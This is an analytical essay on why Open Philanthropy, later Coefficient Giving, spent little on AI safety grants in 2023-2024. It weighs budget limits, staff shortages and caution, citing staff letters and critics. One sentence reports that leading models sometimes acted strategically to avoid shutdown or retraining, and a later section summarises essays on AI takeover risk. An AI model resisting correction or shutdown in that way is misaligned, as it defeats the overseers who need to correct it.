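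The spending increase depended on finding good grants, not more money, so the budget doesn't appear to have been capped. Berger also wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some giving during the FTX era.

In January 2023 the bar was largely a product of the budget, so keeping the bar meant keeping the budget. By March 2024 the bar reflected what the staff thought a grant ought to achieve more than what the donors could afford, because the donors had recovered about half of their losses. If their assets fell from 100 at the end of 2021 to 50 a year later and then rose to 75, they had grown by half since Karnofsky drew up his budget. That budget had already left room for spending to double before it reached the 20-year rate, and with half as much capital again, spending could triple. Open Philanthropy aimed to double it over several years, at an unchanged bar.

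The fall in AI grants in 2023 is harder to interpret. Berger wrote that overall grantmaking on catastrophic risks had not increased much that year, which suggests that it was roughly flat. If so, some of the money that might have gone to AI safety research went elsewhere in the portfolio, and applicants who had lost their FTX funding were competing for it. With a flat budget and more applicants, Open Philanthropy could have turned down some decent AI projects. But Moskovitz had expected an increase in early 2023, and Berger's own explanation was that Open Philanthropy had expanded its staff more than its grants that year.

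### What Good Ventures would not fund

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, including wild animal welfare and research on whether AI systems could have moral status, and not to enter new causes for the time being. Moskovitz explained that each controversial grant also used up some of his and Tuna's time, energy and reputation, which had turned out to be scarcer than money, and that AI safety deserved more of all three. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion site LessWrong and had lost its own Good Ventures funding, thought the restrictions went much further in practice. From what he had heard, the donors would not fund AI policy work that was even slightly right of centre, and he feared that this would push a large part of the field to one side of American politics. In *lukeprog's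 Quick takes*, Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2024) acknowledged that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had "limited funding, staff, and knowledge". He confirmed that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but said that the limits were fuzzy and far narrower than Habryka believed, and that his team regularly sent such proposals to other donors. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for the work, but that after years of searching he had found only a few projects good enough to fund. Habryka was unconvinced. He thought Muehlhauser rarely met the people who could do this work well, partly because of choices that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had made. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding research on the moral status of AI, and to funding a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy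 work, case by case.

Refusing certain kinds of grant doesn't necessarily reduce a donor's total giving. Suppose Good Ventures has $300 million for AI and rules out $10 million in grants to conservative policy groups. Staff can still spend the full $300 million elsewhere in AI, so the total falls only if they can't find other projects worth the $10 million. Doubling the budget wouldn't help the excluded groups, which would need another donor. The restrictions may well have left valuable work undone. But 5% of Good Ventures' giving in those years was less than $40 million across all causes, and the decision came after the low totals of 2023, so the restrictions explain little of a gap that critics measured in hundreds of millions.

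### When the money grew again

By March 2025 the donors were close to the rate at which they would give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy had planned its overall giving around that goal and had not yet recommended abandoning the pace, although timelines seemed to be shortening. That month Berger left open whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster, so the next step was Open Philanthropy's. He did not report that the couple had refused. A major consideration, he wrote, was whether the staff could find opportunities able to absorb the available capital quickly and cost-effectively. When he explained why technical AI safety spending had been too slow in 2024, he did not mention a shortage of money, but blamed trouble hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier research grants.

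The most direct support for the budget explanation dates from a year later. In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving acknowledged some zero-sum choices between worldviews and wrote that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across its causes, so some grants above the bar may have been going unfunded. It also wrote that funding and talent were among the main bottlenecks to progress in technical AI safety by early 2025. But a funding shortage in the field doesn't show that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, was short of money, and the same letter described Good Ventures as eager to speed up its giving.

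Global health then grew alongside AI. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) put the following year's planned commitment to GiveWell's charities at $175 million, and the rise in Good Ventures' available assets since the end of 2023 at about 50%. That rise would have returned the assets to roughly their level at the end of 2021. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised the commitment to $1 billion and halved its global health bar from about 2,000 to about 1,000. Based on figures in GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), $1 billion was about as much as GiveWell expected to grant in the whole year from all its donors. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced faster spending across the entire global health and wellbeing portfolio.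 Meanwhile, AI spending was on course to exceed $1 billion.

The surge in AI grants did not come out of global health, so by 2026 the two portfolios were not dividing a fixed sum. This is weaker evidence about 2023, when the donors were poorer, because a funder that has just lost half its assets can't spend as freely as one that expects to be rich. Coefficient Giving presented the $1 billion as a one-off surge and said the main reason for it was that it now expected much more money in future from Good Ventures and others, though much of this depended on the value of some extremely volatile assets.

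Another reason for the surge also bears on the earlier years. Good Ventures "has long preferred to spend faster", according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), and its advisers were now deferring to that preference more than before. The advisers had, in other words, been slowing the donors down. The remark comes from a post about malaria nets and vaccines, and nobody has said when the preference began or how much faster the couple wanted to spend. It fits with what Moskovitz wrote in 2023 about underfunding existential risk, and it makes the 4% starting rate look much more like the staff's choice than the donors' limit, but it doesn't prove that the donors would have approved an AI budget of $300 million that year.

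## Explanation two: slow grantmaking

A donor with plenty of money can still give away too little if its staff don't have time to evaluate applications. People who worked at Open Philanthropy say this happened there. One member of its AI governance team, who left in early 2026 after two and a half years, regularly saw colleagues reject proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar, or leave them waiting too long, because they had no time to evaluate them properly. Some promising ideas for new projects went unexplored for the same reason.

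In 2024 Muehlhauser, a staff member posting as lukeprog, told the critic who had called Open Philanthropy's spending plans "wildly conservative" that AI safety spending was low mainly because of "lack of staff capacity", at least for the time being. He said Open Philanthropy was trying hard to hire but still couldn't find as many qualified candidates as it wanted, so he asked anyone who wanted faster growth to encourage people to apply.

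Muehlhauser was recruiting when he wrote this, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. But in a list of lessons from the past year, published that spring, Berger also thought Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks. Between 2019 and 2022, grants in that portfolio grew more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff only doubled, so each person handled about three and a half times as much money. When AI risk then became a public issue, Open Philanthropy had too few people to take up all the new opportunities.

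### The technical team

More than ten years ago, Open Philanthropy deliberately prioritized choosing causes and hiring staff over making grants. GiveWell's *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be recommending more/larger grants?* explains that the aim was to be able to eventually direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The plan did not work out well for technical AI safety. *New roles on my team*, Cotra's October 2023 appeal for job applicants, describes what happened. Daniel Dewey ran the programme at first. By about 2020 the team consisted of Dewey, Catherine Olsson and their manager Nick Beckstead, with Asya Bergal spending half her time on it. The first three left for other roles in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the bigger grants and Bergal the smaller ones, until both moved on to other work. Cotra took over in autumn 2022 and spent her first months entirely on applicants who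 had lost their FTX money.

| Period | Who made technical grants | Technical grants |
|---|---|---|
| About 2020 to 2021 | Beckstead, Dewey, Olsson and half of Bergal's time | considerably less than $25 million a year |
| 2022 | Karnofsky and Bergal, then Cotra | about $25 million |
| 2023 | Cotra, with one colleague due to join in the autumn | about $25 million by October |
| 2024 | Cotra, then Peter Favaloro with several junior staff | $46 million |
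| 2025 | Favaloro's team | $157 million |

Cotra noted that technical grants were larger in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, although fewer people were working on them. This counts against the staffing explanation for the earlier period. Three and a half people giving away less than $25 million a year probably had enough time to make more grants. More likely, they saw few projects they wanted to fund on a large scale.

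Cotra's figure of $25 million for 2022 is also hard to reconcile with the outside count of the grants database, which implies about $45 million of technical grants that year even without evaluations. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of "technical". On Cotra's figures, technical funding nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024 instead of falling.

The shortage is much more plausible from 2022 on. For most of 2023, Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical research grants. She put off open calls for proposals because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. She was also wary of funding young founders to start research organisations, which in Open Philanthropy's experience often led to complications that academic grants didn't. No senior person had had time to set a policy on such grants, so each proposal needed its own long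 investigation, which she was hesitant to begin.

Cotra estimated that with more people her team could easily at least double its grants. Doubling them would have added about $25 million a year, a large increase compared with the $46 million that went to AI safety in 2023. But it would not have come close to the $300 million a year that a funder with the shortest timelines on the 2023 contest panel might have spent.

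A reader asked Cotra why she hadn't started hiring six months or a year earlier. She answered that she had only become a grantmaker the previous autumn, and had started a small private hiring round as soon as she had finished with the FTX applications. That reasonably explains her own delay, but not Open Philanthropy's. The organization had lost its whole technical team in 2021 and then had nobody in overall charge of technical grants until she took over.

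### The admission of March 2025

Open Philanthropy looked for an outsider with long experience in technical AI safety to run the programme but did not find one. Favaloro, who had co-written the announcement of the essay contest, took over the programme in late 2024. Cotra moved to tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years.

In March 2025 Berger called the 2024 rate of spending on technical grants, roughly $50 million for the year, "too slow". He wrote that Open Philanthropy should have expanded its support for technical work earlier and more aggressively, and that it was now "playing catchup".

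He said Open Philanthropy had not made this work a higher priority because qualified senior people had been hard to hire and the returns to its past technical grants had been disappointing. He thought it had not updated fast enough on how AI progress was changing those returns. As models became more capable, researchers could test specific predictions about dangerous behaviour and try out countermeasures. He added that it was not yet clear how well the expansion would go.

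Berger also admitted that Open Philanthropy had probably been too slow to hire people for information security. It had recognised early that this work mattered but had not made anyone clearly responsible for it. When he said this, Open Philanthropy had already made a number of security grants and was planning to put in more effort.

The admission about technical work only partly supports the staffing explanation. Disappointment with past grants is a judgement about whether the work was worth funding, and an organisation that has lost enthusiasm for a field is unlikely to search very hard for people to run it. Security is a clearer case of slow hiring, because Berger mentioned no doubts about the value of that work and it still had no one responsible for it.

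Favaloro also gave a mixed account, in a reply to the critic who had complained of "very mixed messages". He agreed that for the past year or two technical grantmaking had been "too bottlenecked" by capacity, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But when he and his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. If he was right, more people to read applications would not have raised spending very much. Open Philanthropy also needed people who knew the field well enough to persuade researchers to propose something better, which takes longer per grant.

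### Was the shortage a choice?

Critics replied that a funder decides how much capacity it has. One told Muehlhauser that Open Philanthropy could, at least in theory, give away more dollars per hour of staff time. Investigating a $5 million grant doesn't take ten times as long as a $500,000 one, so a short-staffed funder can give more by making its grants larger or longer. Open Philanthropy had already done this to some extent, as its growth between 2019 and 2022 shows. Someone at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder in the same field, guessed that Open Philanthropy made about as many grants as the fund did, but that they were 10 to 20 times as large. Larger grants waste more money when they fail, though, and a single researcher can't usefully spend $5 million.

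A funder can also regrant, which means giving a lump sum to other grantmakers and letting them choose the projects. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter that it moved more money and made more grants per employee than was usual for philanthropies of roughly its size. He added that the few big funders that moved a lot more per employee tended to do a lot more regranting. He agreed that regranting could be very effective, and said Coefficient Giving did it at scale when it saw a distinctive case. But he doubted that moving grantmakers "from our payroll to a grantee's" was necessarily a big gain in efficiency.

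He is right that any funder needs people to assess projects. But another funder might recruit people who would never have joined Open Philanthropy, and it could approve grants without waiting for Open Philanthropy's busy managers. A grant of $25 million to smaller AI safety funders in 2023 would have covered the shortfall Cotra described, if they could find projects as good as hers.

Open Philanthropy relied on other organisations' staff in other causes. In 2023 it completed a $150 million Regranting Challenge, which paid outside grantmakers to work on problems that its own programmes didn't cover, such as education and malnutrition. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put Coefficient Giving's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. GiveWell has spent nearly two decades working out what a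 dollar achieves in global health, and no AI safety funder has done anything comparable. Coefficient Giving therefore has less reason to trust an outside grantmaker with billions for AI, though it could still have trusted one with $25 million.

The critics also suggested hiring earlier. Muehlhauser, again as lukeprog, wrote that generalist grantmakers can often start straight out of university, and that four people his team hired early in their careers "moved tons of money" in their first 18 months. But he said a team can take on only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers. In March 2024, Berger expected 10 to 15 hires from the round then ending, but he also worried that too many new staff would be junior. Until that January, the four most senior people on catastrophic risks had all been at Open Philanthropy for at least five years, which he took as a sign that it had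 been bad at letting others lead.

Pay made senior hiring harder. Some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company, and thought they would do about as much good there. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving was considering more competitive pay, though it did not expect to match the companies. It could have tried higher pay sooner, since Berger gave the difficulty of senior hiring as one reason for slow spending in 2024.

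Another critic, who had run an AI policy advocacy group, thought the funders were recruiting from too small a pool. The critic looked up the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy and four other funders on LinkedIn and in official biographies, and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. One grantmaker had spent a decade as a development officer at a mainstream charity, probably raising money. Three had worked for a few years as team leaders or front-line staff at ordinary nonprofits, and two had briefly held unrelated charity jobs.

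This critic cared more about quality than speed, and wanted funders to score applications against written criteria and explain each decision to the applicant. That might well have slowed a short-handed team further. But the census is relevant to the claim that Open Philanthropy couldn't find qualified people. Muehlhauser said he lacked experienced managers. A programme officer from a medical research foundation could not have judged an interpretability proposal alone, but might have been able to manage several young grantmakers who could. It is unclear whether many such people would have taken the job.

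### What changed in 2025 and 2026

After the admission, spending grew much faster than the number of staff. If the number of staff had been the real limit, the two should have grown at about the same rate.

In early 2025 Favaloro's team opened a broad call for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary, and the staff aimed to reply within two weeks and to decide roughly two months after the application.

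Open Philanthropy also changed its approval process for this call so the team could move faster. One of its grantmakers explained in 2025 that approvals had been slow because senior people had to sign off on grants and had little time to do it. Junior staff therefore spent longer on each investigation than they might have liked, so that a senior reviewer wouldn't need to come back with questions. In May 2026 the same grantmaker added a note that this description was no longer accurate.

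The call helped raise technical funding to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The average grant was therefore under $800,000, less than half the $1.67 million average an outsider had found for Open Philanthropy's earlier AI safety grants. The growth in 2025 seems to have come from making many more grants, as one would expect from a bigger team with an open call and lighter approvals.

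Grants became much larger in 2026, and by September AI giving was on course to nearly triple. Berger had warned in March that it might not rise dramatically, because a new organisation at first takes far more staff time per dollar than an existing grantee. That spring, two managers, George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate, led a project to speed up grantmaking. Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and cut steps that caused delay, and a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

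Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. Resolution, a nonprofit, was about a month old when it announced a $160 million grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Of the money, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. If Resolution receives the full amount, the grant will exceed all the technical grants of 2025 combined. The firm part includes a small budget for regranting to outside researchers, so Coefficient Giving is now delegating a little of its AI grantmaking to a grantee.

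Archived team lists give a rough idea of how much of the growth came from new staff. By the former governance grantmaker's count, programme staff working on catastrophic risks grew in number by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26% to 36% a year. At that pace, their number would have grown by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 between 2024 and 2026, while yearly commitments to the wider group of AI programmes grew by a factor of about 6, so each person would have been committing three to four times as much money. Comparing the logarithms of the two factors, because they multiply, new staff account for between a quarter and a third of the growth.

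The lists include biosecurity staff, and the AI teams may have grown faster than the rest. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people across the organisation in 2026. But even if the AI staff had tripled in two years, each person would have been committing twice as much grant money as before.

Open Philanthropy could have simplified its approvals years earlier, since cutting the number of sign-offs didn't depend on better AI models. Berger described the problem in March 2024, when discussing lead poisoning. Open Philanthropy had commissioned a report on lead that came out in 2021, but took another two and a half years to start work in earnest because it chose at each stage to gather more information first. Berger called the delay painfully long and concluded that, in general, staff should act sooner on the best opportunities in front of them. Open Philanthropy didn't simplify approvals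 for a large AI call until a year later, or begin its wider effort to speed up grantmaking until two years later.

The very large grants would have been harder to make earlier. Resolution's plan relies on AI systems that can make real progress on theoretical problems, and its founders say that models have only now reached that point. Epoch AI's renewal is more than double what it had received over the previous four years, and came after it had built a reputation. The donors also had much less money in 2023. Offering several more years of funding to grantees that had already done well would have been a smaller step, and Open Philanthropy had done this for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021.

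In September 2026 Coefficient Giving still described itself as "capacity-constrained" and named staff time as the main limit on its impact. Muehlhauser gave nearly the same explanation in 2024, when yearly commitments to AI were about a sixth as large. Staff were probably short in both years, but that alone can't explain why the 2024 total was so low.

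## Explanation three: justified caution

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two $10 million projects. The first addresses a danger with a 20% chance of ending civilisation. Researchers don't yet know what would help, and the project would cut that risk by one ten-thousandth, from 20% to 19.998%. The second addresses a danger with only a 1% chance of ending civilisation, but experts understand it well, and the project would cut that risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. The second project would reduce the risk to civilisation by 50 times as much as the first. If new evidence doubled the first danger to 40%, the second project would still reduce the risk by 25 times as much.

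By the same reasoning, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff could have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, or even 50%, and turned down most AI grant applications without contradiction, because even a large risk justifies a grant only if the grant reduces it.

The size of the danger still matters, because removing the same share of a larger danger saves more lives. If the end of civilisation would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the first project saves 160,000 lives on average, at about $60 each. *$1 billion is not enough*, a 2026 essay urging the OpenAI Foundation to give faster, uses a figure of about $5,000 per life for good global health charities. The first project would be less cost-effective than those charities only if it removed less than one part in 800,000 of the danger. A funder that practises worldview diversification may reject the comparison, but it gives a sense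 of how little an AI grant has to achieve to match them. Someone who thinks the risk is high can defend low spending only by arguing that the available projects were nearly worthless or harmful, or that the money would do more good later.

### Few projects were ready

The most direct evidence for caution is that Favaloro went looking for what Open Philanthropy was missing and was surprised by how few excellent technical projects were ready to fund. Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter similarly describes the field's first years as short of both talent and "strategic clarity", meaning nobody was sure what work would help. The organisation therefore paid mostly for training and young research centres, and gave them a lot of freedom.

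The best reply is in the same letter. Berger wrote that many of Open Philanthropy's best grants had been "deeply inframarginal", meaning so far above the funding bar that they would have deserved money even from a much smaller budget. But before there was anything to fund, Open Philanthropy's staff had to recruit a founder or more or less build the new organisation themselves.

Suppose the funding bar is 10 points of good per dollar, and a new organisation that scores 50 needs $5 million. Funding it does 200 million points more good than spending the same money at the bar. The funder would need to spend $100 million on existing projects that score 12 to gain as much. Staff who spend a year recruiting founders may therefore do more good than staff who spend it reviewing applications, even if they grant much less money that year.

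This supports caution about money, since a bigger budget would not have produced the founders. But it undermines the claim that good grants were scarce, because staff could create them. Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that there were dozens of projects his colleagues thought someone should start, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders, says that "critical, basic problems" in AI safety have no one responsible for them.

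The defence also fits 2026 better than 2023. When Cotra was running technical grants nearly alone, she was wary of young founders and hesitated to begin the long investigations they needed. So the low total for 2023 doesn't seem to be the result of a team being too busy creating organisations to make grants.

### Disappointing research and better models

Berger gave two reasons for the slow spending in 2024, and one was disappointment with earlier technical grants. That reason is reasonable, because if the first $25 million a year of research has achieved little, the next $25 million will probably achieve less unless something changes.

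Advances in AI made more safety research possible. In 2018, a researcher who worried that an AI system might resist being switched off had to reason about imaginary systems or build toy ones. By early 2025, as Berger noted, there was emerging evidence that leading models sometimes acted strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained. Researchers could now measure how often a model did this and test ways to stop it. Coefficient Giving wrote in its March 2026 letter that by early 2025 a lack of useful research approaches was no longer one of the main obstacles. According to its October 2025 appeal to other donors, AI progress had also attracted many more qualified researchers.

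If research would become productive only once models improved, it made sense to save the money until then. But a funder following that plan should have been watching for the change and had a team ready to expand. Open Philanthropy had no sizable technical team and, by Berger's account, reacted too slowly.

Another funder, the smaller and independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, reacted sooner. According to the October 2025 appeal, Open Philanthropy was glad that the fund had been supporting technical work before Open Philanthropy's own expansion that year. Open Philanthropy evidently came to think that some of the technical work it hadn't funded had been worth funding, though the appeal doesn't estimate its value.

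Cotra has described a different kind of caution, about how well a grantmaker should understand a grant. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, she said she had tried to divide her work in two. She handled renewals and approaches from people Open Philanthropy knew fairly quickly, based on signs such as a good research record. For other grants, she wanted to be able to defend the decision on technical merits. This second kind of work led to a detailed call for tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). That call resulted in $25 million in grants, and a broader companion call resulted in another $2 million to $3 million.

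Cotra thought this depth helped because it let her work with researchers to find the best version of an idea. But she acknowledged that a sceptic could say she should have put in far less effort and funded twice as much, picking the easiest good grants in ten areas. Doubling the two calls would have added about $28 million. Her managers also had doubts about her approach but let her try it. Some of the low spending in 2024 therefore came from her choice of method, which she made without first finding that grants in the other areas were poor.

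### How much a small field can absorb

In 2026, the blog The Counterfactual published a plan for spending billions on AI safety. The plan argues that research could not absorb that much money because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It proposes putting billions into media and politics instead, where a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $10 million and a presidential campaign can cost over $1 billion.

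Even if an industry can absorb more money, spending it may not reduce the risk. The same plan reports that a well-reviewed documentary about AI, the field's biggest media project so far, sold roughly 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States. The author blames the film's distribution and wants programmes made for streaming services. A cautious donor could reasonably want to see one of these succeed before funding more.

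Critics of the 2023 budget were asking whether a field that got $46 million from Open Philanthropy could have used $100 million or $300 million, not billions. The plan quotes more relevant evidence from Julian Hazell, who made AI grants at Coefficient Giving. His team had tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and the team thought the spread of impact per dollar had "stayed about the same". If the earlier budget had used up most of the good projects, the extra grants should have been noticeably worse.

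This evidence is weaker because Hazell was judging his own team's grants while encouraging people to become grantmakers, as he does in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. The supply of good projects may also have tripled that year, in which case the previous year's smaller budget could have been about right. Berger's account of 2025 suggests that at least part of the improvement was new.

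### Grants that do harm

A funder has reason to leave money unspent, even when the danger is enormous, if a grant can make matters worse. Suppose nine grants each do one unit of good and a tenth does five units of harm. Together they do four units of net good, and refusing the tenth raises the total to nine.

One reader of *$1 billion is not enough* argued that giving away $10 billion a year productively is close to impossible. The reader expected that much money to attract fraud, and particularly feared that in AI safety a lot of confused, mediocre research would make the good work harder to find. The author replied that holding waste to 0.1% takes more than a hundred times as much effort as holding it under 10%, and that delay does more harm than the waste. But the author was thinking mainly of global health, and agreed that giving well is hard in less established fields like AI safety.

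The reply also deals only with waste, such as the money lost to a fraudulent grant. A grant that speeds up a dangerous technology can do harm worth many times its cost. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's post, a commenter called the 2017 grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and took it as a reason for care. But a small budget did not prevent that grant. Good Ventures gave the $30 million in a year when its AI grants came to only about $43 million.

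Political work also risks provoking a backlash. Berger wondered in March 2025 whether safety advocates had gone too far in ways that contributed to one. He noted that the original version of a California AI safety bill seemed to have stirred up some thoughtful and influential opponents. He hadn't predicted how strong the opposition would be. This is a decent reason to be selective about advocacy, but a much weaker reason to hold back on interpretability research, which is unlikely to provoke organized opposition.

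### Saving for a better year

Grilo, who had analysed the early AI grants, offered a general argument for trusting the funder's pace. A donor should spend so that its last dollar does equal good in every year. If the last dollar would do three units of good in 2025 and two in 2029, the donor does more good by moving money from 2029 to 2025, and should keep moving it until the two are equal. A donor that follows this rule and still spends little in 2025 must expect an extra dollar to do as much good in later years.

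Someone replied that Open Philanthropy seemed short of staff, especially for technical grants. A funder can't move spending to 2025 if its staff don't have time to make the grants that year. Grilo answered that the rule also covers hiring, since a donor should spend on staff until the last dollar of salaries does as much good as the last dollar of grants. He said he did not know whether Open Philanthropy had the balance right, but that anyone who expected its marginal grants to become less valuable over time was implying that it had made mistakes.

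Grilo was right about the implication. But the rule describes a donor that makes no mistakes, so it can't show that Open Philanthropy made none. Berger, who was inside the organisation, judged that it had made one. Hiring is also slow. The technical team fell apart in 2021, and a funder that notices in 2023 that it needs experienced grantmakers has missed two years in which it could have recruited them.

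Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives funders a reason to plan for a later date. It compares three cases, in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each case, it multiplies how much someone could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by how good the future would be without one. It roughly estimates that the future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mostly because a tiny group is more likely to seize power when progress is very sudden. It also rates the future as more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, where authoritarian governments have more influence.

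On these figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth about as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. According to the note, experienced researchers who can start immediately could plausibly exceed that ratio and should plan for the earlier date. Funders probably can't, because new projects need time to grow and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to use well by 2027. The note therefore suggests that funders working to prevent a takeover should concentrate on dates closer to 2035.

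The authors admit that they might easily have reached a different ranking on another day. Even if their ranking is right, a donor planning for 2035 shouldn't necessarily wait. They give the example of building an AI safety field in China, which would take a long time and matters most if AI comes late, and they warn that putting off some of this work would mean some loss. Their worry about whether the field could absorb the money also concerns sums hundreds of times larger than Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI budget.

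MacAskill and Davidson make the boldest case for waiting. In their conversation for Forethought, they argue that AI able to replace human workers would remove the hiring problem that makes organisations hard to expand. A foundation that couldn't find ten good interpretability researchers in 2023 could later pay for thousands of AI ones. They also expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. Karnofsky made a more modest version of this argument in 2023, when he defended keeping a reserve for the period just before transformative AI.

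The published rebuttal, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, objects that in such a world people may already have lost their influence. To Carol N, waiting until AI is much more capable and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment looks a lot like letting AI take over. She would rather use AI for good now, while people still have some control over it. MacAskill himself worries that learning to give money away well may depend on years of real experience that no amount of AI labour can shorten, in which case a donor who saves everything will lack that experience when the time comes to give.

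According to the rebuttal, MacAskill thinks donors should still fund the good opportunities available now while they save, and he puts these at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He was speaking in 2026, when there was more to fund. Still, a donor could have accepted his case for saving and spent considerably more than $46 million in a year.

### What happened to projects that lacked money

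A proper test of the caution argument would follow the applications that Open Philanthropy refused from 2022 to 2024 and compare them with the ones it funded. Without that comparison, the evidence comes from individual cases, mostly later ones.

In May 2026 the writer Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser's appeal for more grantmakers by naming five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million and do more good than harm with it. They included METR, which measures what AI models can do, and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Alexander had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which assesses applications over a month or two. He argued that if such quick, common-sense grants worked, Coefficient Giving could make them too, and if they didn't, the fund should stop making them.

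Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might want more of its funds to come from other donors. Its use for the money might do more good than harm but fall below the funder's bar. It might have found room to grow only after the funder's staff finished their last investigation. Or it might be in a queue that nobody had time to deal with. Only the second reason is caution, and Muehlhauser didn't say how common each one was. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five organisations, most of them within the past year.

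The history of MATS counts against being too selective about small grants. Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project by students linked to a Stanford group. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger wrote that many of Open Philanthropy's most important grantees had not looked important at the start.

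Berger chose a successful grant as an example, and the letter doesn't say how many similar grants failed. But when a few successes do most of the good, a funder can accept many failures. When EA Funds announced a new fund for early AI projects, it said it expected most grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional big success to make up for the rest. If a $250,000 grant has a 5% chance of producing another MATS, each one would cost $5 million on average, which would be cheap. This supports making more small, risky grants but not spending much more in total, because 100 grants of that size would cost only $25 million.

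### Better grants for other donors

According to the October 2025 appeal, outside donors could usually do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with the idea that the field had run out of good uses for money. If Good Ventures' last grant scored 10 on good done per dollar, then grants scoring 20 to 50 were still unfunded.

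It doesn't follow that Good Ventures should have had a larger AI budget. If Good Ventures had been able and willing to make a grant that scored 50, the staff should have recommended it ahead of the one that scored 10. Something other than the budget must have prevented that grant, such as Good Ventures' choice of areas, a group's need for other donors or a shortage of staff time.

Part of the multiple may come from how matching works. If a grantee wants no more than half of its money from Good Ventures, an extra dollar from someone else lets Good Ventures add a dollar of its own. Crediting both dollars to the outside donor makes the donation look twice as effective, even if each dollar does only as much good as Good Ventures' usual last dollar. This is fair if Good Ventures would otherwise have left its dollar unspent, but it is double counting if that dollar would have gone to another grant.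 The appeal doesn't explain how the staff arrived at two to five.

So the claim weakens the case for caution about the field as a whole, but caution about what Good Ventures in particular could add may still have been justified. The claim also dates from October 2025, after technical grants had begun to expand, so the multiple for 2023 could have been higher or lower.

### What the staff could have known

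In late 2022 a high bar was easy to defend. The donors had lost about half their assets, past technical research had disappointed, and language models were only starting to become useful subjects for safety research. But the staff had reason to prepare for models to become more useful. Cotra had just put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 35%, and models would have to become far more capable to reach that point.

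By late 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff could see that technical research was becoming more productive. Cotra launched her call for tests of AI agents because she wanted early warning if they were about to become very effective, and she pushed applicants to make their tasks much harder than those in existing tests. Since Open Philanthropy was willing to spend $25 million on measuring capable models, it had reason to ask what else researchers could now do with them. For 2024, then, it is a weak defence to say that nobody could have seen the change, though staff could reasonably have disagreed about how much more productive the research would become.

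Other things were hard to foresee. In 2019 nobody could have known that a students' side project would grow into MATS, with around 100 people in each cohort. In 2023, staff couldn't count on the new wealth from AI companies that now makes it attractive to build organisations before the funding for them arrives. The arguments Forethought published in 2026 can't explain decisions Open Philanthropy made two or three years earlier, except where people like Karnofsky were already making those arguments.
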